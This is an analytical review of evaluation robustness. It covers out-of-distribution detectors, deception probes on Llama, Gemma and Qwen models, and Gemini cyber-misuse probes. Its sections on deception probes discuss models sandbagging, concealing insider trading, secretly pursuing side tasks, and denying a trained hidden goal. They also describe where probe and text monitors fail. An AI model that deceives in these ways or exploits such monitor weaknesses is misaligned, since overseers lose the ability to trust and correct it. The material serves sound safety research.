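The same caveat applies to their significance tests, which used Welch's t-test and so also treated the two sets of scores as independent. For each pair of detectors, they counted how many simulations it took to find a significant difference in AUROC. Five or fewer were enough in only six cases, and for several pairs even 1,000 were not enough. But stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more likely, so some of the smaller counts may be too low.

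ODIN, temperature scaling and OpenMax usually beat the baseline across splits, though not in the Tiny-ImageNet case. Any ranking of the three methods based on five splits is mostly luck.

Using a separate dataset as the unfamiliar data avoids splitting classes, but researchers must still choose which dataset to use. Kirchheim and colleagues trained classifiers on part of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and tested the baseline on other kinds of image. It detected photographs of house numbers more easily than the held-out CIFAR-100 classes. Random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph, tended to be harder to detect than either. The scores also varied widely between seeds.

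### Ink colour and the choice of layer

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (February 2026), Anthony, Liang and colleagues tested 40 detectors with 3,795 combinations of settings. They used far more seeds than most studies, training 25 classifiers for each test with different seeds and training subsets. They claim that detectors are better at spotting a hard-to-see artefact when it resembles what the classifier looks at to do its job, but this conclusion depends on the layer. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

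Their main example is a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. Some photographs contain ink marks or colour charts, which the classifier never saw in training. The Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This is surprising because lesions are reddish, and one would expect a detector to spot things more easily when they look less like the training data.

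The colour of the ink also changes which detector looks best. On red ink, the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.770, ODIN 0.728 and the softmax baseline 0.698. On green, purple and black ink together, the Mahalanobis method came last with 0.636, behind the baseline at 0.687 and ODIN at 0.724.

With 25 seeds, the gap between colours is very unlikely to come from luck in training. The seeds are weaker evidence against luck in the images, because only 22 photographs had red ink alone and every classifier was tested on the same 22. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.77 from 22 positive images has a standard error of about 0.06, so the 0.13 gap between red and other ink is only about two standard errors. The colour chart sample is much larger, with 947 charts in colours similar to a lesion. The table gives the Mahalanobis method's AUROC for three types of classifier.

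| Classifier | Red ink | Other ink | Charts in similar colours | Charts in other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| VGG16 | 0.800 | 0.524 | 0.744 | 0.741 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.795 | 0.694 | 0.915 | 0.912 |

The gap for ink is large with all three classifiers. For the charts it is 0.013 with one classifier and 0.003 with the other two, which is too small to matter in practice. These figures exclude charts that cover more than a tenth of the image, because those were easy to detect in every colour.

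An experiment on chest X-rays gives better evidence that the effect is real. Anthony and colleagues trained one set of classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts on normal X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another set on copies with the heart darkened. They then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. With bright hearts, the Mahalanobis method detected bright squares better, and its AUROC fell by 6.3% from the brightest squares to the darkest. With dark hearts, it detected dark squares better, and its AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest squares to the brightest. Since only the heart's brightness had changed, the colours of the test images cannot explain the reversal.

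Two further tests used photographs of pills and metal nuts, with only 18 inked images of pills and 16 of nuts. The "similar" ink colour is poorly defined for the nuts. Blue and black are almost equally far from the colour of the metal, and the paper labels blue as similar in one place and black in another.

The choice of layer is the least settled. The Mahalanobis method can read activations at 66 places in ResNet18. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most of them, but at some the difference disappeared. A team that had used only one of the layers where it disappeared would have found no colour effect, even with 25 seeds. Anthony and colleagues give this as a reason to test many settings.

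The headline figures use the best layer for each type of artefact, chosen by its average score on that same artefact. Averaging over 25 seeds leaves little inflation from picking the best run. But someone using the detector in a clinic would not know in advance which artefact to expect, so they could not choose the layer this way.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs because the Mahalanobis method gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. In their skin classifier, the directions most sensitive to ink colour tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large change in colour could add little to the distance. When they removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, the gap shrank for several activation-based detectors, but not all.

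Lightly varying the colours of the training images at random raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC from 0.770 to 0.856 on red ink and from 0.636 to 0.709 on other ink, while the classifier's accuracy barely changed. The detector was the same, so the improvement came entirely from how the classifier was trained.

### When only the classifier's training changes

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examined the effect of training much more broadly. It compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with the same architecture and training dataset (ImageNet) but different training recipes. These included the original recipe from 2015, various ways of altering the training images, training against adversarial attacks, and newer recipes that aim for maximum accuracy. The study ran 21 detectors on every model with eight sets of unfamiliar images,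 for a total of 9,408 combinations.

They grouped the eight test sets by how different they are from ImageNet, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor accounted for. The type of test set accounted for 34.2%. The detector, which is what most papers in this field are about, accounted for 7.1% on its own, and the training recipe for 9.7%. The interaction between detector and recipe accounted for 21.1%, so which detector does best depends heavily on the classifier's training. The interaction's share rose to about a third when they excluded the hardest group of test sets, on which most detectors struggle. These shares depend on which recipes are included, and some of the 56, such as very strong adversarial training, would be unusual choices for a real product.

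The ranking of detectors was only partly consistent across the 56 models. Some detectors were better than others on average. If all 21 were equally good, each would have an average rank of 11, but the detectors SCALE and GRAM averaged 5.15 and 6.54, and the softmax baseline was among the lower-ranked methods. However, SCALE's results varied a lot between recipes, and it did best on or near the original recipe, which researchers commonly use to develop and test new detectors.

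ReAct, which caps unusually high activations before computing a score, is the clearest example of a gain that depends on the training recipe. The table compares it with a simpler score, the largest logit, on four of the models. It shows false-positive rates at a 95% true-positive rate, and lower is better.

| Training recipe | Classifier accuracy | False-positive rate, largest logit | False-positive rate, ReAct |
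|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 (both, plus other techniques) | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct keeps its lead with MixUp and CutMix, though both scores get much worse. With TorchVision 2 it trails by 11 percentage points. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to changes in the activations. In a classifier trained with the original recipe, unfamiliar images produce a distinctive activation pattern that ReAct exploits. The newer recipes shrink the activations and push many close to zero, and the pattern fades. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed from the original.

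Krumpl and colleagues retuned ReAct's setting for each model instead of keeping a default that suits the original recipe, which makes the comparison fairer to ReAct. However, they had only one model per recipe, so they could not separate the effect of the recipe from the luck of a single training run. Four of their models allow a rough check because their recipes are nearly identical (adversarial training with an attack strength of zero or close to it). Averaged over all detectors and test sets, these four had AUROCs between 0.884 and 0.889, whereas the full set of 56 ranged from 0.706 to 0.897. Luck in training therefore seems to matter much less than the recipe for the overall average, though it could matter more for individual detectors.

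The table also shows that a more accurate classifier can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Across all 56 models, detection improved as accuracy rose to about the original recipe's level, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. A team that upgrades its classifier and keeps the old detector could lose much of its protection, and the accuracy figures would not show the loss.

### Tuning on outliers that nobody will have

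In ODIN's original evaluation, researchers chose settings such as $\epsilon$ separately for each test set, using a sample of the same unfamiliar data that they later tested on. Researchers tuned the best-known version of the Mahalanobis method in much the same way. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, object that a real user would not have examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Having them would make the problem much easier.

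Tuning a detector on the outliers used to test it favours detectors with many settings. Suppose detector A has no settings and gets an AUROC of 0.80 on two sets of outliers, X and Y. Detector B has one setting with two options. The first gives 0.90 on X and 0.70 on Y, and the second gives 0.72 on X and 0.88 on Y. If researchers tune B on the same outliers they test it with, it averages 0.89 and beats A by 0.09. If they tune it on each set and test it on the other, the same detector averages 0.71 and loses by 0.09.

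Techapanurak and colleagues adopted a test of the second kind, which Shafaei and colleagues had proposed. It tunes a detector on one set of outliers, tests it on all the others, and repeats this with each set in turn. Shafaei and colleagues had concluded that no existing detector was ready for practical use, especially on images. The softmax baseline has nothing to tune, so it scores the same under either procedure.

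Techapanurak and colleagues also proposed a detector with no settings to tune. It replaces the classifier's last layer with one that compares the direction of the activations with a learned direction for each class. They report that it beat ODIN and the Mahalanobis method by a large margin when those two methods were tuned on outliers other than the test outliers, and was at least comparable when they were tuned on the test outliers. The new layer slightly lowers the classifier's accuracy, from 81.0% to 78.5% in the worst case they list.

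They also noticed that the cropped outlier test images distributed with ODIN's code, which many later papers reused, had a black frame two pixels wide. A detector could score well by reacting to the frame. Tuning on images from the same set could make this worse by favoring the settings that respond most strongly to the frame.

Newer studies still partly have this problem. Anthony and colleagues tried one version of the softmax baseline, 15 of ODIN and 66 of the Mahalanobis method on ResNet18, and reported the version of each that did best on the artefact being tested. Having more versions to choose from could explain some of the Mahalanobis method's lead on red ink. Krumpl and colleagues tuned on a separate validation set that included unfamiliar images. That is closer to what a user could do, but the results may still depend on which images were in the set.

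### A gain that mostly held

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) introduced TRUSTED, an out-of-distribution detector for text, in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. It averages a text's activations over all layers, then measures how close the result is to the centre of the training data. In one of the more thorough tests of a new detector, they compared TRUSTED with other detectors on three language models, varying the seed, training dataset, outlier dataset and amount of training, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The table gives the average AUROC for each language model.

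| Language model | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis, last layer | TRUSTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.896 | 0.959 | 0.974 |
| DistilBERT | 0.882 | 0.941 | 0.973 |
| RoBERTa | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.963 |

TRUSTED beat the Mahalanobis method on all three models. The Mahalanobis method beat the softmax baseline by about 0.06 on two of them but by almost nothing on RoBERTa. Its score also depended on the layer, averaging 0.938 across the three models on the last layer but only 0.717 on the logits, far below the baseline's 0.897.

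The choice of layers matters for TRUSTED too. When Colombo and colleagues applied its scoring rule to the last layer alone, it scored 0.926, slightly worse than the Mahalanobis method on the same layer. Averaging over layers lowered the Mahalanobis method's score to 0.812, so TRUSTED's gain comes from combining its scoring rule with averaging.

Although TRUSTED did better overall, the older Mahalanobis method beat it when the training data was TREC, a set of questions sorted by type (0.990 against 0.976). Mahalanobis also overtook TRUSTED on RoBERTa after more than 10,000 training steps, so a team that trains RoBERTa for that long may be better off with Mahalanobis.

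## Deception probes and the wording of the training prompt

Changing how an image classifier is trained can ruin an out-of-distribution detector even when the detector itself stays the same. Deception probes seem to be sensitive to a smaller choice, the wording of two short instructions in their training data. The main evidence is the 2,000-probe sweep in which Natarajan and colleagues attributed 70.6% of the variance in performance to those instructions. The sweep is close to a multiverse analysis of deception monitoring, but it covers some choices far more thoroughly than others.

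### How an instruction-pair probe works

Language models rarely lie unprompted, so researchers have few natural examples to train on. To train an instruction-pair probe, such as the baseline of Natarajan and colleagues, they use ordinary facts instead. They present each fact as the model's reply twice, once under an honest system prompt (a standing instruction at the top of the conversation) and once under a deceptive one. At one chosen layer, they record a vector of activations $h_t$ for each token $t$ of the reply except the last few.

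Logistic regression then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$P(\text{deceptive prompt}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

high for vectors recorded under the deceptive prompt and low for the others. To score a new response of $T$ tokens, the probe averages over them:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot h_t+b)=w\cdot\bar{h}+b.$$

The probe learns how the instruction changes a model's activations, and researchers hope the activations change similarly when the model misleads someone without being told to.

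The wording could matter because different prompts can change different activations. Suppose a model had only two activations, A and B. One deceptive prompt raises A by 1, and another raises A by 0.6 and B by 0.8. If a real lie raises B alone, only a probe trained with the second prompt will react to it.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained two probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one using instruction pairs and the other using short role-play scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

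These scores are excellent, but the false-positive rate comes from chats unrelated to deception, so it is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag an honest answer from a model under pressure to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

### The 2,000-probe sweep

For this kind of probe, Natarajan and colleagues varied the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads. They generated most of the prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sixteen pairs target specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Another 34 contrast honesty with dishonesty in general, with phrasing that ranges from "Always tell the truth" to paragraph-long descriptions of a reliable assistant. The remaining seven are controls built around non-deceptive behaviours, such as joking.

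The facts came from the original dataset or from 11 alternatives, which ranged from simple comparisons to chains of inference and included one control with no facts. The table shows the share of the variance due to each choice on Gemma 2 9B.

| Choice | Options available | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 57 | 70.6% |
| Layer | 3 | 2.7% |
| Facts | 12 | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 5 | 0.6% |
| Unexplained, including interactions | | 23.6% |

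On Llama 3.3 70B, the only other model in the sweep, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%.

Even a choice with no effect would appear to explain some of the variance by chance, and more so if it had many options. With $k$ options and $N$ probes, its expected share would be about $(k-1)/(N-1)$. That is 2.8% for 57 prompt pairs and 2,000 probes, so the number of prompt pairs accounts for very little of the 70.6%.

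The small share for the layer is much less convincing, since the sweep used only three of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, all between 20 and 31. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested all the layers in a game where Gemma 2 9B had learned to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained on conversations with allies ranked the true bit perfectly in conversations with rivals at some earlier layers. At the final layer its AUROC was 0.006, so its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. This was a truth probe rather than an instruction-pair probe, but it shows that changing only the layer can reverse a result in this model.

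The usual rule for picking a layer can also select one well outside the range in the sweep. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) pick the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For the original instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B, this rule gives layer 4, probably because the two prompts are easy to tell apart almost anywhere in the network. They instead used layer 22, which did best on a separate role-play dataset.

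The seven control pairs could have inflated the share of variance attributed to prompts. Natarajan and colleagues do not say whether they included these pairs in the sweep. Suppose that, among the other 50 pairs, differences between prompts contribute a standard deviation of 0.05 and all other factors together contribute the same. The prompt's share is then 50%. Now add seven control pairs whose probes score 0.20 lower on average, with the same spread among themselves. Controls make up 7/57 of the prompts, so the gap adds $\tfrac{7}{57}\cdot\tfrac{50}{57}\cdot 0.20^2\approx 0.0043$ to the prompt variance of 0.0025. The share rises to 73%, although the choice among deception prompts matters no more than before. These numbers are invented, but the real effect would be easy to check by repeating the analysis without the controls.

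The paper also does not explain how 2,000 of the 57 × 12 × 5 × 3 = 10,260 possible combinations were chosen. A random fifth would be plenty, judging by the fairness study, in which a random 1% was enough to identify the most important decisions. But if some prompts appeared mostly with one layer or one set of facts, the variance shares would mix the effects of these choices. The regularisation constant may account for some of the unexplained variance, since Natarajan and colleagues tuned it during the sweep but did not list it as a factor.

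Finally, the sweep did not vary the test data. According to the main text, Natarajan and colleagues scored the probes on a validation set of 150 responses from three datasets, although a figure caption refers to the evaluation datasets. The sweep therefore supports only the conclusion that, for scores on those data, the choice among these prompts mattered much more than the choice among these facts or among three neighbouring layers. The matching figure on Llama makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one model, but both sweeps could share the same design flaws.

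### Choosing the prompt before or after the test

Even if prompt wording explains a large share of the variance in probe performance, better wording may not bring a large gain, because much of that variance could come from prompts that make the probe worse. When Natarajan and colleagues used the validation set to choose one prompt for all ten test datasets, mean AUROC rose by 0.032. The gain was 0.108 when they instead reported the best of the 16 targeted prompts on each test dataset.

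The smaller figure is closer to what a user could expect from one general-purpose probe. But it has a weakness too, because the validation responses came from only three of the ten datasets. One of the three, AI Liar, has 54 responses, and if those include the 50 set aside for validation, only four were left for testing.

The larger figure depends heavily on a few datasets. MASK, which appears three times in the table, is a benchmark that pressures models to make false statements about facts they can otherwise state correctly.

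| Test dataset | Default prompt | Best targeted prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |

The top three account for more than half of the total gain across all ten datasets, and even the improved scores are poor for a monitor. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626 on the dataset with the largest gain, so about 0.25 of that 0.323 gain comes from correcting the direction of its scores. Nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples.

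When the best prompt is chosen on the test data, some of its lead is luck. The known-facts dataset has about 200 responses, so by a standard approximation an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.036. If 16 prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the average by 1.77 standard errors, or 0.063. The errors are surely correlated, since all the probes are tested on the same responses, and a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the lead to about 0.035. That could be a noticeable part of an average gain of 0.108, but it is far smaller than 0.323.

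Natarajan and colleagues argue that someone who knows in advance what kind of deception to look for can achieve the larger gain. To test this, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds, worded differently from the training prompts. The probe for the matching kind of deception beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 datasets. It ranked among the top three probes on eight, compared with three expected by chance. It scored nearly perfectly on some datasets, including 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes, but many of the other probes also did well on those.

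They also split each of the original test datasets in half, chose the best targeted prompt on one half and checked its rank on the other. It came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time. The rankings were stable only where probes worked well. On the dataset about doubling down, the average rank correlation between halves was 0.20.

The gain from choosing a prompt is therefore not just luck, but the two tests assume different prior knowledge. The split-half test requires labelled examples from the situation the monitor will face. Knowing only the kind of deception is less useful, since the matching prompt ranked outside the top three half the time. A team with only that knowledge could probably beat the default prompt, but 0.108 looks like an optimistic estimate of its gain.

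### What the probe learns from the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues think prompts matter so much because they change the deceptive intent that the probe learns to detect, whereas different facts change only the content. One of their examples may complicate this explanation. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay information, and an airline executive asks about known software problems with the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

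von Klinski and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They gave three models system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and collected false answers, along with true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. In this version of the test, a probe can succeed by recognising the system prompt. In another version, both answers appear under the flat-earther prompt, so the probe has to tell them apart some other way. A separate test pairs a false answer that follows a formatting instruction with a true answer that breaks it. The table gives AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

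| Training data | Different system prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer obeys, true answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair using "dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pair using "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts, no honesty instruction | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

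The "dishonest" and role-play probes reconstruct the two that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained. Both are defensible, and they differ by only 0.08 on the easier test, but by 0.38 when the persona prompt is the same. The two instruction-pair probes differ by 0.39 under the same persona prompt, even though their training data is nearly identical. That difference can't be attributed entirely to the single changed word, because the researchers also used different methods to fit the two probes and to choose their layers.

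The last column suggests that these probes partly detect disobedience. The original instruction-pair probe is trained only on true facts, so every example labeled "deceptive" is a true statement from a model told to deceive. The probe can separate the examples by detecting this conflict between statement and instruction, to the extent that the model anticipates the end of the sentence. It would then score lies as less deceptive than honest statements whenever the model's instructions or role require lying. This may be why the default probe scored 0.374 on MASK, although Natarajan and colleagues used a mix of true and false facts, which should have weakened the effect.

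Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row. In some of its training examples, the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly, and the labels depend only on whether the answer is true. They designed this training data to pass the obedience test, so the probe was bound to do well on it. Its 0.976 under the persona prompts is more informative, because those prompts did not appear in training. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe based on asking the model "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for shortcuts, but only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the same persona prompt.

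These scores also depend on the rule for labelling lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the statement fits the role the model is playing. Someone who regards role-play as honest would need a different test.

Jayabahu describes the underlying problem in terms of labels. An instruction-pair probe learns whether the instruction was deceptive, but its user wants to know whether the model lied. Let $d_h$ be the rate at which the model lies under the honest instruction and $d_d$ the rate under the deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree on a fraction

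$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

of the responses. A model that lies 5% of the time under the first instruction and 60% under the second gives 77.5% agreement. A probe could identify the instruction perfectly and still be a mediocre lie detector.

Jayabahu also separated the effect of a prompt on the probe from its effect on the activations. He tested 14 versions of a system prompt for the ally-and-rival game on Llama 3.1 8B. AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he trained a new probe for each version, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when he trained one probe with a reference prompt and reused it for all 14. On the conversations where the new probe scored 0.080, the reused probe scored 0.986, although both had been perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies.

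The 70.6% in the larger sweep also measures variation between newly trained probes, all tested on the same data. A company that trains one probe and keeps it would take this risk once, and its scores would not necessarily swing every time a customer writes a new system prompt. However, Jayabahu's game has one-character answers, and reusing a probe is not always safe. A probe that had learned to read a bit stated in the prompt scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work the bit out.

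### New styles and new datasets

The different sets of training facts in the sweep all appeared in the same format, so their share of only 2.5% does not show that training data hardly matter. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to train probes on lies about one subject and test them on others. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000, but every example used the same template, and Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned the template instead of anything about deception.

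In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed and the task stayed the same. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the mean AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles that were not in training. The model and the type of probe were the same, which suggests that narrow training data caused the collapse.

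Probes have an even harder time generalizing to a different kind of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 on reports about such trades and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's activations contained the relevant information.

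They then tried restricting the role-play probe to a few principal components, the directions in which its training activations varied most. When labelled target examples helped them choose 8 to 15 components, the score rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. When they had no target data and asked an LLM judge which components looked likely to generalise, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. As with the prompts, the largest gains required examples of the deception the probe was meant to detect.

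The problem seems to extend beyond probes. Anthropic fine-tuned whole models to recognise their own lies, and the models scored about 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

### Larger models and more varied training data

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much more stable results in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, labelled for whether the model contradicts something already established in the conversation. To monitor an AI agent, they insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then take the difference between the two scores. This cancels any tendency of the probe to score the whole conversation high or low.

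On Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model, changing this question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a side task. On Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, it moved AUROC by at most 0.06. The training data were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

This is good evidence that larger models can make a probe less sensitive to wording, but Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the question at test time and did not retrain their probes with 57 different instructions. In the sweep by Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt's share of the variance was as high on a 70-billion-parameter model as on a 9-billion one, although the absolute spread could still have shrunk. The instruction-pair probe that scored 0.438 under persona prompts also used a 70-billion-parameter model. Size alone is not enough, and the variety of the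 FIBS data, whose training questions already come in many wordings, probably helps too.

A range of 0.06 can still matter when a probe's lead over other monitors is small. On SHADE-Arena, the best FIBS probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that reads only the agent's visible actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more specific question for BashArena, about a "hidden side task", because vaguer ones caused false alarms in long sessions. A different question could plausibly erase leads of 0.010 and 0.004. The advantage looks more robust at a 1% false-positive rate, where one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did on the largest Qwen model.

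One of their experiments shows that a system prompt can still change a probe's results substantially. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. The model behaved normally with free customers, so it may have had no hidden goal to deny in that setting. As with the flat-earther, whether this counts as a failure depends on what the model believes while playing a role.

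A team with even a few real examples of the deception it fears could train a probe on those instead of the instruction pair. In work first presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on MASK. With one to ten dishonest responses, using all 340 available honest responses instead of an equally small number raised AUROC by 0.055 on average over ten random splits of the data. With 50 to 150 dishonest responses, the extra honest ones raised it by only 0.007.

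These gains are averages over the five probes with the highest AUROCs, so they may be somewhat inflated. In the spam experiments, doubling the number of positive examples with synthetic ones from a language model also helped, adding 0.026 for the five best probes. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty made performance worse, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style.

The stability across random splits applies to new examples from the same dataset. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test their honesty probes on another kind of deception. Extra negative examples barely helped their email-trained spam probes classify text messages, and with 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives lowered AUROC by 0.011.

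## Misuse probes for Gemini trained with 100 seeds

Tyagi and Heimersheim averaged their deception results over ten random splits of the data. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead varied the random seed that sets a probe's starting weights, training each of their cyber-misuse probes 100 times. They concluded that a probe's design matters far more than its seed. That holds for some of their comparisons, but several of the best designs were indistinguishable, and one of the largest gaps comes mostly from a badly trained baseline.

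### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

The probes estimate whether a user's request is for help with a cyberattack. The training set has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It contains no long prompts, because storing and loading their activations takes a lot of resources.

The test data deliberately differ from the training data. The harmless training prompts come from one Google product, and those for validation and testing come from another. Validation uses only prompts unrelated to coding, and testing uses only coding prompts. The long test prompts bury a request in code from public repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. Other test sets contain known jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards) and attacks that a language model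 rewrote as stories.

### Turning token scores into one score

All the probes read the activations $x_t$ of each token $t$ at the model's middle layer. The simplest is a linear probe with mean pooling, which averages $w\cdot x_t+b$ over all tokens, as the instruction-pair deception probes do.

The non-linear probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which outputs a vector $y_t$. An attention probe then computes a weighted average, with weights that it learns:

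$$s_{\text{attention}}=\frac{\sum_{t} e^{q\cdot y_t}\,(v\cdot y_t)}{\sum_{t} e^{q\cdot y_t}}$$

In this formula, $v\cdot y_t$ is the token's score and $e^{q\cdot y_t}$ is its weight. The probe has several of these heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$, and adds up their outputs. *Attention probes*, a post from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, proposes replacing fixed rules such as the mean with this kind of layer.

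Kramár and colleagues selected a third design for most of their further experiments. It computes the attention average over a moving window of ten tokens and keeps the highest value. For one head,

$$s_{\text{rolling}}=\max_{t}\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had earlier used the maximum of plain rolling means.

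Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each, every harmless token scores −1, and each harmful token gets 20 times the attention weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is −0.94, the attention average is about 0.01 and the rolling maximum is 5. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the rolling maximum is still 5, but the attention average falls to −0.99 because there are so many more harmless tokens.

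Taking a maximum risks false alarms, which become more likely as prompts get longer. MultiMax, a more extreme design, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The study also includes two designs from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds, so they had the system score each design with several seeds.

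### A single error score

Kramár and colleagues compare probes on the test data with the same weighted error that they use to set thresholds. Their published scores match the following formula, where $a$ is the average false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, $m$ the average share of attacks missed and $h$ the average false-positive rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity:

$$L=\frac{50a+5m+2h}{57}$$

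The table shows the test results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to classify the requests.

| Error rate | Linear, mean | Attention | Rolling attention (selected) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions flagged, short | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
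| Security questions flagged, multi-turn | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

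The selected probe beats the linear probe by 3.54 percentage points. Long attacks account for about 1.7 of those points, known jailbreaks for another 1.2, and short attacks like those in the training set for less than 0.1. The better design therefore helps mostly on unfamiliar data, and a study that tested only short, plain attacks would have found a much smaller advantage.

### Why the starting weights matter

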